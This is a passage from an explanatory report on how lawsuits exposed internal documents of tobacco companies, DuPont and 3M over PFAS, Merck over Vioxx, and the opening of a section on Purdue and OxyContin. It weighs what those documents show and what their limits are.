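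The companies had objected to indexing their documents. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Consent Order* (2011) released Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds from having to record every person, organisation and brand mentioned in a document. Instead, they paid UCSF $6.25 million to improve its search tools. Recording these mentions helps researchers find documents such as a memo that names a scientist only in its text, which a search by author or recipient would miss.

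The order also limited what the companies could black out. They could hide the name of an employee disciplined for lateness, but not the name of one disciplined for marketing to children. The government or the health groups could challenge up to 75 newly posted documents a month if they thought a company had hidden too much personal information.

### The San Francisco library

UCSF's collection began with the Brown & Williamson papers that reached Stanton Glantz in 1994. *The move to open* recounts that he put them in the university library, the industry sued, and the university won. A 2001 gift from the American Legacy Foundation, which the Master Settlement Agreement had created with the companies' money, paid for a much larger archive. The library later gathered documents from the company websites and the depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford in one place.

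The tobacco archive held 15,022,505 documents, or about 92.6 million pages, when the duty to publish expired in September 2021 (Tasker, 2021, *Tobacco Document Depository Closes, but Access Remains Open at UCSF*). The UCSF Industry Documents Library, which houses the archive, now also includes chemical, food, drug and fossil fuel papers and an opioid archive shared with Johns Hopkins University. Its full collection had passed 26 million documents by 2025 (Tasker, *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*).

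The tobacco archive is still growing because of one newer company, the e-cigarette maker Juul Labs. A later count by Glantz found 17,893,389 documents in the archive, of which 2,880,772 came from Juul. The other 15.01 million or so almost exactly match the 2021 figure, so the cigarette companies' part seems to have stopped growing when their duty to publish ended. *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public*, by Glantz, reports that the Juul files have since reached 4.9 million.

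### From private production to public archive

The state first needed a consent judgment to make these papers available beyond the plaintiffs' lawyers. An ordinary settlement is a contract, but a company that disobeys a consent judgment can be in contempt of court, and the judge keeps the case open to deal with violations.

The choice of custodian mattered about as much. The Minneapolis and Guildford depositories opened under the same judgment, but Guildford, which BAT ran itself, was far harder to use. Lasting funding was also necessary. The companies stopped paying for the Minneapolis depository when their duty ended, whereas UCSF's tobacco archive has an endowment from the former American Legacy Foundation. An index of individual documents makes the papers usable and lets outsiders notice when some are missing. Without a duty to release documents produced in later lawsuits, the archive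 would have ended with the papers of the 1990s.

The easiest provision to overlook is one that appoints someone to enforce the settlement. North Carolina settled with Juul in June 2021, and the agreement gave the company twelve months to identify everything it wanted to withhold or black out. Two years after the settlement, none of the documents were public, Glantz (2023) complained in *Federal Judge orders Philip Morris to release documents from Juul litigation*. He suspected a dispute over redactions but did not see why that should delay every document. By July 2024, UCSF had 2.2 million Juul documents online.

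The health groups in the racketeering case could go to court themselves, without waiting for a state official. They asked Judge Paul Friedman, who had taken over the case from Kessler, to make Philip Morris publish 875,000 documents from lawsuits over Juul. The company argued that the judgment covered only cigarettes. Friedman disagreed and ordered publication in 2023, but he set no timetable.

### What people have done with the files

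By 2021, more than 1,000 publications had cited the tobacco documents. Tasker credits this research with helping to save millions of lives. A citation count can't establish that, and many other things were reducing smoking over the same years, so individual studies are easier to judge.

Kelley Lee and Jeff Collin used the Guildford papers to investigate cigarette smuggling into China, a trade that leaves few public records. They compared official figures for legal imports with BAT's own sales figures and found large discrepancies. *The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco* reports that, according to the company's papers, 25% of profits came from "transit" trade with China. "Transit" was BAT's code word for smuggled cigarettes.

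*Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) examines a 2001 report on supposedly less harmful tobacco products. The Food and Drug Administration had commissioned the report from the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government. Tan and colleagues used about 1,000 company documents to reconstruct how Philip Morris hired lobbyists to find a way into the process and had lawyers compile reports on the committee's members. They also obtained 80 files from the institute's parent body to check the other side of the correspondence. The companies were pleased with the report, but Tan and colleagues concede that the committee might have written the same report without the companies' efforts.

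In 2024 the health news site STAT used the Juul files to report that two New York University professors who defended vaping had not disclosed ties to the company. Several journals then published clarifications (Glantz, 2024, *UCSF releases 350k more Juul documents bringing total to over 2.2 million*).

The World Health Organization cited documents from the Minnesota case in MPOWER, its package of tobacco control measures, to show governments how the industry worked against them. Hurt, Ebbert and colleagues also report in *Open doorway to truth* that researchers from about 70 countries have studied the documents.

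### What is still missing

Finding nothing in the archive is weak evidence that nothing happened. At Guildford, 181 files went missing without explanation. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a study of the industry's joint lobbying bodies, describes its findings as probably conservative because the companies had destroyed documents.

The companies also still withhold many documents. By February 2014 the indexes listed 328,000 documents from the previous ten years, and about 60% of them were closed as privileged or confidential. Some of these claims may be wrong. LeGresley and Lee, in *Analysis of British American Tobacco's questionable use of privilege*, looked for papers that BAT had withheld at Guildford but that had been released elsewhere as duplicates. They judged the privilege claims improper for 49% of the documents they reviewed, according to the UCSF Industry Documents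 Library. They reviewed a small group chosen because the claims looked inconsistent, so the rate across all the papers BAT withheld could be much lower.

Lawsuits also determined which companies' papers are in the archive. Japan Tobacco was not part of the Master Settlement Agreement and has published nothing comparable. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* counted 24 cases involving the company by May 2008, against 3,329 for BAT a few months earlier. Anyone using the archive to compare the two companies could easily mistake fewer lawsuits for better conduct. Even within the Minnesota material, the most heavily used set consists of documents the plaintiffs had picked out as incriminating.

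When the Minneapolis depository closed to the public on August 31, 2021, it still held about 851 boxes of papers that the companies called privileged. Neither the public nor the depository's staff had ever had access to them, according to *USA v. Philip Morris USA, et al* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021). UCSF offered to store them under lock, and the surviving companies said they would keep their own papers forever if the court told them to. In 2022 Judge Friedman sent privileged papers back to their owners and told them to keep the papers for at least five years, until 2027. *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2022) repeats that instruction.

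## What did lawsuits reveal about PFAS?

PFAS are a family of more than 12,000 synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water and hardly break down in the ground or the human body. DuPont bought one of them, PFOA (also called C8), from 3M and used it to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia.

The C8 files began to come out because one farmer sued DuPont, whereas the tobacco files came out because a state with a large legal team sought them. The farmer's lawyer took what he found to a regulator, and the settlement of a later case paid for a large study of whether the chemical made people ill. The litigation therefore produced evidence about the harm, which the tobacco suits had not needed to do.

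### From a farm to the EPA

Robert Bilott, a lawyer at a Cincinnati firm, brought *Tennant v. DuPont* in 1999 for a West Virginia farmer. (*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) dates the suit to 1998.) The case revealed that DuPont had dumped more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA, and that the chemical had seeped into the ground and reached the Ohio River and local water supplies. Discovery also showed that DuPont and 3M had evidence of harm to health and the environment as early as 1976.

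DuPont's in-house lawyers expected the story to get out. In a 2000 email about the farmer's lawyer going to the press, one of them, Bernard Reilly, wrote that "the plant recognizes it must get public first… better late than never".

The documents could easily have stayed in Bilott's office after the farmer's case settled in 2001. But he told a House Committee on Oversight and Reform hearing on PFAS that he had first warned the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 years earlier (*The Devil They Knew*, 2019).

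The EPA could act on this kind of evidence without proving that C8 had hurt anyone. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a chemical company to tell the agency about information suggesting that a product poses a substantial risk. To prove a violation, the agency must show what information the company had in its files and when the company reported it.

The EPA filed two complaints against DuPont in 2004 and later added four counts based on information it obtained after starting the case. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, which EPA (2005) called its largest civil administrative penalty, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. Seven of the eight counts concerned risk information that DuPont had failed to report, some of it dating from 1981.

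DuPont admitted no liability. A spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting rules differently from the EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*. Its general counsel, Stacey Mobley, told reporters that DuPont could have fought the case for several years but wanted to move on (CBS News). Because DuPont settled, no judge decided whether its reading of the rules was reasonable. The settlement totaled less than 2% of the $1 billion in annual revenue that DuPont reported from PFOA.

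Information from the case also helped justify the EPA's orders on drinking water near the plant, according to the agency's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*. The first order, in 2002, required DuPont to provide clean water only where C8 exceeded 150 parts per billion. The threshold fell to 0.5 in 2006 and to 0.07 in 2017, about one two-thousandth of the original. The EPA attributes much of that drop to newer health research, and the 2002 order came before the reporting case began.

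### The science panel

Bilott also brought a class action, *Leach v. DuPont*, for people who had been drinking the water. DuPont publicly denied that there was any evidence of harm. Its files were not enough to settle whether the water had harmed them, because the company had studies of rats, dogs, monkeys and small groups of workers, but no comparable study of the tens of thousands of neighbours who had swallowed small amounts of the chemical for years.

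The two sides therefore agreed to have independent scientists find out. Their settlement created and funded the C8 Science Panel, which analysed data from more than 69,000 people and carried out over a dozen new studies. Bilott said the work cost more than $30 million and took seven years.

By 2012 the panel had reported a "probable link" between C8 and six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure in pregnancy. The settlement defined a probable link as one that was more likely than not. DuPont had agreed that if class members later sued over these conditions, it would not dispute that C8 could cause them. Each person still had to show that C8 had caused their own illness. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, settled about 3,500 of these claims for $670.7 million.

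Later evidence supports some of the panel's conclusions more strongly than others. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* (Grandjean, 2026) compares them with a 2022 review by the US National Academies. The academies found sufficient evidence that PFAS are associated with kidney cancer and high cholesterol, but only suggestive evidence for thyroid disease, colitis and high blood pressure in pregnancy. They also found sufficient evidence for reduced fetal growth and weaker antibody responses, which were not on the panel's list. Philippe Grandjean, who was an expert witness for Minnesota against 3M, considers the evidence on high blood pressure in pregnancy sufficient but rates the link to colitis as only possible.

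Even so, the panel's work had an authority that a party's own experts rarely have. In Minnesota's later suit, for example, the state's economist reported that children who died in one contaminated suburb were 171% more likely to have had cancer than children who died in unaffected areas. The case settled before a jury could hear challenges to the finding.

### Thirty-nine documents

Documents that Bilott obtained through legal discovery also supplied a small public collection at the San Francisco library. Gaber and colleagues read all 39 PFAS documents the library held by late 2020, which date from 1961 to 2006. They checked each one for six strategies that earlier researchers had identified in tobacco and other industries, such as suppressing unfavourable research. They then searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found 595 papers on PFAS toxicity published between 1940 and 2002,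 only 66 of them before 1980.

The earliest document is a 1961 report by Dorothy Hood, DuPont's chief of toxicology, who found that Teflon materials enlarged the livers of rats at low doses and advised handling them "with extreme care". In 1970 an employee at Washington Works noted that DuPont's Haskell Laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In 1980 a communications memo that DuPont shared with 3M described C8 as having "a lower toxicity, like table salt". That comparison might be defensible for C8 that is swallowed, but it would have been poor guidance for workers who inhaled it.

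Gaber and colleagues conclude that the industry knew of this toxicity forty years before the public health community did. The forty years run from animal findings in 1970 to the science panel's findings on human disease, which began to appear in 2011. But journals were already publishing animal studies that showed liver damage in the 1980s, and in 1980 3M's medical director published a paper reporting raised levels of fluorochemicals in workers' blood. Gaber and colleagues also give a gap of at least 21 years, which is a safer figure.

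The documents on pregnancy are more damaging. In 1981 a study of pregnant rats found eye defects in the fetuses, and DuPont moved women of childbearing age away from C8. The company had also asked workers about their pregnancies. Of the eight pregnancies in the period it examined, two produced babies with eye defects, and one of those babies also had a single nostril. That April, in prepared answers for employees, DuPont wrote, "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont." It added that it would investigate further because of 3M's results.

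About 3% of American babies have a major birth defect. At that rate, chance would produce two or more cases in eight births only about one time in 45. The defects also affected the same organ as in the rats. Two cases among eight cannot prove a cause, but a worker who was pregnant or hoping to be would have wanted to know all this, and the company did not tell its employees. Grandjean notes that a second rat study gave less worrying results, and the following year DuPont decided that women could return to the areas where they might be exposed to C8.

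DuPont's neighbours learned even less. According to Bilott's testimony, the company found C8 in the local public water supply in 1984, at levels above its own safety guideline, but did not tell officials or residents. By 1988 it had classified the chemical as a confirmed animal carcinogen and a possible human one. In 1991 it drafted a standby press release saying that C8 had "no known toxic or ill health effects in humans" at the levels detected. The local water utility told its customers about C8 in 2000, and passed on DuPont's assurance that the company's exposure guidelines protected their health.

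Gaber and colleagues had only 39 documents, which came from the files of a lawyer who had been suing DuPont. They acknowledge the small number but expect later releases to strengthen their findings. They found no documents about funding favourable research, but Minnesota's much larger case against 3M soon showed that this was weak evidence that no such funding had occurred.

### Minnesota against 3M

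3M made PFAS in Minnesota for about fifty years and buried much of the waste in unlined pits. The state sued in 2010, alleging that the chemicals had contaminated the drinking water of more than 100,000 people. Swanson (2019), in *Testimony of Lori Swanson*, puts the documents produced at 27 million pages and the depositions at about 200. (Lori Swanson was the attorney general who brought the suit.)

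By late 2017 the state was claiming $5 billion in damages and asking to add punitive damages. 3M's *Litigation Related to Historical PFAS Manufacturing Operations in Minnesota* records that the company asked the judge to end the case, partly because the state had sued too late. The parties settled on February 20, 2018, the morning the trial was due to start. 3M agreed to pay $850 million, mainly for drinking water and water sustainability projects. It denied doing anything wrong and insisted that it had acted legally at the time, KROC News' *Minnesota and 3M Settle Multi Billion Dollar Lawsuit* reported. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2018), it added: "we have never believed there is a PFC-related health problem". (PFC is an older name for these chemicals.)

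The attorney general's office put the state's exhibits online, where Minnesota Attorney General's *3M Lawsuit* still lists them. The final list, Minnesota Attorney General's *Second Amended Exhibit List* (2018), had 777 entries, which the state's lawyers had chosen to win a trial. Many of the exhibits carry a second stamp showing that 3M had already produced them as confidential in an earlier private suit, *Palmer v. 3M*, and a protective order had kept them from the public. According to Lori Swanson's *Swanson v. 3M Company*, a similar private suit, perhaps the same one, was dismissed in 2009.

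The exhibits included the kind of evidence that Gaber and colleagues had found missing from Bilott's collection. Minutes from a 2003 meeting at 3M refer to "selective funding of outside research", and the state cited other documents to show that 3M got the right to review and edit drafts in return for funding. In 2008 an academic who reviewed PFAS papers for journals advised 3M by email to keep "bad" papers out of the literature, because they could be hard to refute in litigation.

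The most important exhibits concern PFAS in human blood. In August 1975, two university researchers, Warren Guy and Donald Taves, told 3M by phone that they had found organic fluorine, a sign of industrial chemicals such as PFAS, in human blood from several American cities. Guy asked whether Scotchgard, 3M's stain repellent, might be the source. A 3M employee wrote in his record of the call, "We plead ignorance." That November, a 3M laboratory found that the researchers' data matched PFOS, a chemical 3M made that is closely related to C8.

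The company did not tell the EPA until the late 1990s. When 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS and PFOA, it said it had discovered in 1997 that the chemicals were widespread in human blood. 3M's senior vice president gave Congress a similar account, writing that better technology in the 1990s had shown the company how widespread they were (Rutherford, 2019, *The Devil They Knew*). Better instruments would have found the chemicals in more people and at lower levels, but 3M had good reason to suspect in 1975 that they were widespread, and could have said so. In 2006 it paid the EPA $1.5 million over studies it should have reported.

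### How much can a memo prove?

Swanson told Congress that 3M's lawyers advised the company in 1979 to conceal that the chemical in the blood was PFOS. The exhibit supporting this claim is an undated timeline that someone at 3M compiled later. It attributes the story to Richard Newmark, a chemist who worked on the blood samples, and includes reminders such as "Can we locate any of those reports?" Newmark was in a position to know, but a letter from the lawyers would have been much stronger evidence.

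The 1975 papers also record cooperation that a short quotation would leave out. The employee who pleaded ignorance privately thought the least unlikely source was a chemical that 3M sold to DuPont, but he called even that "pretty far-fetched". He recommended that 3M's scientists work with the university researchers. Another employee told Guy that 3M made PFOA, and in December three 3M staff visited the researchers and agreed to help identify the chemical. It doesn't look as if these employees had already decided to hide the answer. The main evidence of concealment is what 3M did after its laboratory found the match.

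Some 3M employees disagreed with the company's position. In 1988 Eric Reiner, a scientist there, objected to perpetuating "the myth" that its fluorochemical surfactants were biodegradable. He said his division had earlier refused to approve tests, partly because it saw no benefit in producing negative data. Richard Purdy, an environmental specialist, resigned in March 1999 and sent the EPA a copy of his resignation letter. He was right that PFOS was building up in wildlife, but he also claimed a "greater than 100% probability" of harm to sea mammals. No probability can exceed 100%, so he may have meant that the estimated dose exceeded a harmful one.

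Managers' decisions are better evidence about 3M as a whole than what any of these people said, because the decisions show what the company did with its scientists' warnings. In 1998 a committee of 3M scientists recommended telling the EPA that the chemicals were in the blood of the general population, and an executive overruled them. In May 1999, weeks after the EPA received Purdy's letter, the same executive sent the agency details about contaminated eaglets that 3M had left out of an earlier report. DuPont's decision to move women workers in 1981 is also evidence that its managers took the rat study seriously, whatever they thought of the two births.

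None of this settles whether the chemicals harm people at ordinary levels of exposure, and 3M's main defence is that they do not. Rutherford argued that laboratory animals had received far higher doses than people encounter, and that the way PFOA causes liver tumours in rats probably does not apply to humans. She also noted that the International Agency for Research on Cancer rated PFOA only as "possibly carcinogenic". In 2023 the agency moved it to its highest category, carcinogenic to humans. That rating concerns whether a substance can cause cancer, so it does not directly answer her point about dose. But she was arguing about the general population, and people near Washington Works had been drinking much more C8 than most Americans.

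### The suits since

The largest settlements came in 2023. 3M agreed to pay American public water systems about $10.3 billion over 13 years, and three companies that had inherited parts of DuPont's business agreed to pay $1.185 billion. The EPA also alleged that year that Chemours had repeatedly exceeded its limits at Washington Works for discharging PFOA and the chemical that replaced it.

Plaintiffs have found it harder to get a second science panel. In 2018 Bilott filed *Hardwick v. 3M* for a firefighter with PFAS in his blood, seeking a panel to study the chemicals' effects on people across the country. A federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2023 for lack of standing, because the firefighter could not plausibly trace the particular chemicals in his blood to the companies he had sued.

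Scientists are still using internal papers to check the published research. Grandjean compared a draft of a study of 3M workers' health with the version 3M authors published, and found that the published version contained selected and edited results from only four of the draft's tables. He says the draft reached entirely different conclusions, and in a 2018 letter to the journal he raised the possibility of scientific dishonesty. A 3M author replied without admitting any error. By 2026 the journal had not retracted the article, and scientists and regulators had cited it more than 300 times.

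## What did the Vioxx lawsuits reveal about Merck's trial data?

The drug company Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Discovery in the lawsuits, mostly after the withdrawal, produced evidence of what Merck had known about these risks while it was selling the drug, and how much of that it had told doctors and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

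The FDA was already receiving results from Merck's trials, so several of the most revealing Vioxx documents concern data the agency already had in part. DuPont and 3M, by contrast, had kept important findings from the EPA for years.

### From approval to settlement

The FDA approved Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. It belonged to a new class of painkillers that were expected to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the Senate in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken Vioxx in trials before its approval, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes.

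Merck then ran VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, to check whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. The results, in 2000, showed more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx. Nobody in the trial took a placebo, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The published article presented the difference as a benefit of naproxen. The FDA received the results in June 2000, but the drug's label did not describe them until April 2002. The chairman of the Senate Finance Committee criticised the delay.

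Merck got clearer evidence from a placebo trial testing whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. The trial's safety board halted it in September 2004 after patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes than patients on placebo. The difference appeared after eighteen months. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30. More than 80 million people had used it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

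Two years later Merck faced more than 14,200 lawsuits. It had won four trials and lost four, according to Claims Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006). In late 2007 it set up a $4.85 billion fund to settle the claims without admitting that Vioxx had harmed anyone. The Washington Post's *Maker of Vioxx Is Accused of Deception* (Brown, 2008) put the number of suits by then at 26,500.

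### Three missing heart attacks

The New England Journal of Medicine published the VIGOR results in November 2000. The article gave heart attack rates as percentages, which corresponded to 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. But by the end of the trial there had been 20 on Vioxx. The journal's editors learned of the other three heart attacks in 2001, when the FDA published updated figures, and assumed they had happened too late for the authors to include.

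The journal's editors changed their minds in November 2005, after plaintiffs' lawyers deposed its executive editor, Gregory Curfman, according to ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation*. The lawyers had subpoenaed a memo dated July 5, 2000, indicating that at least two of the article's authors had known about all three heart attacks four and a half months before publication, and before they submitted either of two revisions. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) recalculated the results in *Expression of Concern*, a formal notice of doubt about the article.

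Adding the three missing heart attacks raised the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00, but it had a larger effect on the article's claim about who was in danger. The article had separated patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts, about 4% of the Vioxx group, from everyone else, and concluded that the risk differed between them. All three heart attacks occurred in the second group, where the count rose from 9 on Vioxx and 4 on the comparison drug to 12 and 4. These numbers are still small enough that the difference could be due to chance, but they make the article's distinction much less reassuring for an ordinary patient.

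Merck replied that the heart attacks came after a cut-off date it had set in advance, and that it had told the FDA about them in 2000. It did tell the FDA, and the editors found out from the figures the FDA published. The cut-off was in February 2000. Even if Merck set it before anyone saw the results, it only explains why the three heart attacks were not in the main analysis, and the authors could still have mentioned them in a sentence. It also doesn't explain why somebody deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before the first submission. In HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*, Curfman attributed the deletion to a Merck editor.

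Before Vioxx went on sale, some of Merck's scientists were worried about its effects on the heart. In a study from 1996–97, the drug roughly halved urinary traces of prostacyclin, a substance that helps keep blood from clotting. Emails released through the litigation show Merck officials trying to soften the academic authors' interpretation of this result. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007), whose authors had worked on the litigation for plaintiffs, reports that the study's wording was changed at Merck's request. A statement that Vioxx decreased the body's production of prostacyclin was replaced with one that the enzyme it blocks "may play a role" in that production. The original finding gave Merck a reason to look for heart attacks, but it was not evidence that the drug caused them.

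Merck's board paid a law firm $21 million to find out whether senior managers had knowingly endangered patients. The firm concluded in 2006 that they had not, though it criticised public statements that played down the risks, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*. An outside securities lawyer was unimpressed, saying "We're not paid to be impartial," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*.

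### Two ways to count deaths

Merck also tested Vioxx against Alzheimer's disease, and these trials did have placebo groups. Study 078 enrolled 1,457 people with mild cognitive impairment to see whether the drug prevented Alzheimer's. Study 091 gave Vioxx or placebo for a year to 692 people who probably or possibly had the disease already.

Plaintiffs' lawyers hired Richard Kronmal, a biostatistician, as an expert witness, and he received the raw data in discovery. Several of Merck's analyses became public as exhibits in *Humeston v. Merck*, a New Jersey case. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses these exhibits to compare the deaths Merck counted internally with those it reported to the FDA and in medical journals.

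The counts differ in which patients they include and for how long. An on-treatment analysis counts patients only while they are taking the study drug and for a short time afterwards, often 14 days. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps all patients in their randomly assigned group, even after they stop taking the pills. Suppose a patient becomes breathless on Vioxx, stops taking it and dies of heart failure a month later. The on-treatment count would exclude that death. An intention-to-treat count would include it, but would also include a patient who died in a car crash a year after stopping. On-treatment analysis can be better for detecting a harm that ends when the patient stops the drug.

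Merck planned to analyse safety in these trials by intention-to-treat. One of its statisticians did that analysis in April 2001 and found about three times the risk of death on Vioxx, but in July Merck sent the FDA different figures.

| Deaths (Vioxx / placebo) | Study 091 | Study 078 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck's internal analysis, April 2001 | 13 / 3 | 21 / 9 | 34 / 12 |
| Merck's report to the FDA, July 2001 | 14 / 8 | 15 / 9 | 29 / 17 |
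| Journal articles, 2004 and 2005: on treatment or soon after | 9 / 2 | 24 / 15 | not combined |
| Journal articles: after stopping treatment | not given | 17 / 5 | not combined |
| Kronmal's intention-to-treat count, all data | not given separately | not given separately | 57 / 29 |

Each group had about 1,070 people, so the raw death counts are easy to compare. In study 078, the report to the FDA counted deaths only until 14 days after treatment ended. It included six fewer Vioxx deaths than the internal analysis and the same number of placebo deaths. In study 091, the FDA report covered a longer period than the internal analysis, the study year plus three months instead of the year plus 14 days. It included one more Vioxx death and five more placebo deaths.

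Merck had therefore counted deaths for a shorter time in one study and a longer time in the other, and both changes made Vioxx look safer. Together they reduced the ratio between the two death rates from about 2.9 to 1.7. If Merck had stopped counting 14 days after treatment in both studies, the published figures for 091 and the FDA figures for 078 would give 24 deaths against 11, a ratio of 2.2. This does not prove that anyone chose the periods to get that result. But Psaty and Kronmal note that the report did not clearly explain its counts, so an FDA reviewer would have had trouble seeing how the periods affected the result.

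The internal estimate was probably somewhat too high. It was based on 46 deaths, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.55 to 5.77 times the risk of death on placebo. With the complete data, Kronmal found 2.13 times the risk. Much of the increase came from heart disease, which killed 21 people on Vioxx and 6 on placebo.

#### What the FDA could see

The FDA noticed the excess deaths in study 091 anyway and wrote to Merck about them on December 5, 2001. Chance alone would produce such an excess only about one time in 40. The FDA asked whether the safety board for study 078, which was still running, knew about the excess. Merck answered that 078 had no safety board. It had not told the local ethics committees either, because it did not believe there was a safety issue. It called the differences "small" and "most consistent with chance fluctuations".

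A month before the FDA's letter, Merck circulated slides for an internal meeting about its Alzheimer's trials, including a third that it had stopped early. The intention-to-treat analysis showed that patients on Vioxx had 2.56 times the risk of death, a result that chance would produce about once in a thousand trials. The on-treatment analysis showed 2.43 times the risk. Merck's answer to the FDA was inconsistent with both of its own analyses, which makes this the most damaging comparison in the documents.

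The FDA had enough data to ask the right question but lacked Merck's analysis, which would have helped it judge the answer. Merck sent the intention-to-treat data in 2003 without detailed analysis or comment. The agency could also fail to make good use of information it had. In November 2004 Kweder told the Senate that all of Merck's trials of long-term use had safety monitoring committees, although Merck had told the FDA three years earlier that study 078 had none.

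FDA reviewers had recorded 29 deaths on Vioxx and 15 on placebo by March 2002, as KFF Health News' *2002 Study Submitted to FDA Showed Possible Heart Risks Related To Vioxx* reports. Outside researchers did not notice until early 2005, when one came across the reviews on the FDA's website. Vioxx's 2002 label cited early results from an Alzheimer's trial as showing no increase in heart risk. *Under-reporting of cardiovascular events in the rofecoxib Alzheimer disease studies* later combined all three Alzheimer's trials, which had ended by April 2003, and found that Vioxx more than tripled the risk of confirmed cardiovascular death.

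Study 078 ran for about two more years after the internal analysis, and in that time another 20 people died in the Vioxx group and 12 in the placebo group. Vioxx patients were also more likely to develop Alzheimer's, the disease the drug was supposed to prevent. Psaty and Kronmal think a safety board would have stopped the trial early, which seems likely given both results.

Merck responded in 2008 that the accusation of misrepresenting the deaths was "just plain wrong" and that it had given the FDA complete mortality data. It had done so by 2003, but not in July 2001. James Fitzpatrick, a lawyer for the company, told Brown that Merck had informed the FDA it was still collecting data. He also argued that the on-treatment deaths already showed a clear disparity, so the other deaths would not have changed the analysis. Merck's slides support his claim about the disparity, which makes it hard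 to see why the company told the FDA that the differences looked like chance.

Another Merck spokesman dismissed the critics as "people in the pay of trial lawyers". Trial lawyers had paid Kronmal but not Bruce Psaty, and the threefold estimate came from Merck's own statistician.

### Who wrote the articles?

The journal articles on the two Alzheimer's trials listed the deaths without testing whether the difference between groups was statistically significant, and described Vioxx as "generally well tolerated". Eight of the 078 article's eleven authors worked for Merck. Joseph Ross and colleagues (2008) used the litigation documents to check Merck's Vioxx papers for ghostwriters, who write an article without appearing as authors, and guest authors, who put their names on work that is largely someone else's.

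Brown reports that one contractor sent Merck a list of articles with an "intended author" and an "intended journal" for each. Another billed $23,841 for a 20-page manuscript whose authors were still "TBD". A draft of one of the Alzheimer's papers named nine Merck employees, followed by "External author?" Of 72 articles in the study, 50 listed only an academic author, and only half disclosed the author's financial ties to Merck, according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*.

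Senate investigators found a similar exchange, reported in the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley says new reports buttress effort for greater transparency from drug makers* (2008). In 2000, a professor told one of these contractors that it would not be appropriate to take payment for work on a manuscript. An employee who had offered him $2,000 asked colleagues, "Should I offer to issue the check as a research grant?"

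Fitzpatrick compared the contractors to a professor's research assistants. Steven Ferris, the second author of one of the Alzheimer's papers, objected that he had spent many hours reviewing the records of 195 patients. And when a writer in The Rheumatologist searched the public database of documents, the search confirmed some cases of ghostwriting but not others. For one accused author, the only document was an unrelated grant request to a different drug company. The evidence is strong for some particular articles, then, but it does not justify suspecting every academic on the list. (Monsanto's files later raised the same question about research on Roundup.)

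### A trial run by the marketing division

In 1999 Merck began another trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen, called ADVANTAGE. Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008) used documents from two lawsuits to argue in *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* that it was a seeding trial, a study that looks like research but is run mainly to get doctors to use a product. They found that Merck's marketing division had designed the trial and handled its data, and that Merck had hidden this from the patients, the participating doctors and the ethics committees. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, once Vioxx was on sale, Merck tracked how many prescriptions those doctors wrote for it and for a competing drug.

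Merck insisted that the trial had scientific aims. Its head of scientific affairs complained in MM+M that the critics had read a limited selection of documents and confused the company's research staff with its marketers. Outsiders could easily have mixed up Merck's departments, and a trial can serve both science and marketing. But the prescription counts had no obvious use in a study of stomach problems.

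The trial's published article also left out some participants' deaths. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, the article's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said Merck had written the initial paper and then sent it to him for editing. When asked about one woman whose death people at Merck had debated, he said he had relied on the heart data the company gave him.

*Bad seed?* (2008) reports that an editorial accompanying the study by Hill and colleagues called it the first documentary proof that seeding trials exist. Psaty told ABC7 New York that he thought such trials were to some extent standard practice, but that they became public only through legal discovery. ADVANTAGE had patients, a comparison drug and a medical journal article, so a doctor invited to take part would have had little reason to ask which department had planned it.

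## What did the opioid lawsuits reveal about Purdue and OxyContin?

Most of the Vioxx documents came out in the few years after Merck withdrew the drug. Purdue Pharma's took much longer, and its painkiller OxyContin stayed on sale the whole time. Patients and states were suing the company by 2001, and federal prosecutors had reviewed its files by 2006. But until 2018 and 2019, the public learned little about what Purdue's owners and executives had known.

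### What Purdue said and what it knew

OxyContin went on sale in 1996. The tablet releases the opioid oxycodone over twelve hours, so it could hold more of the drug than an ordinary pill, and anyone who crushed it could get the full dose at once. The FDA approved a label in December 1995 stating that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue had run no clinical trial to test this. It also trained its sales representatives to say that fewer than one patient in a hundred would become addicted.

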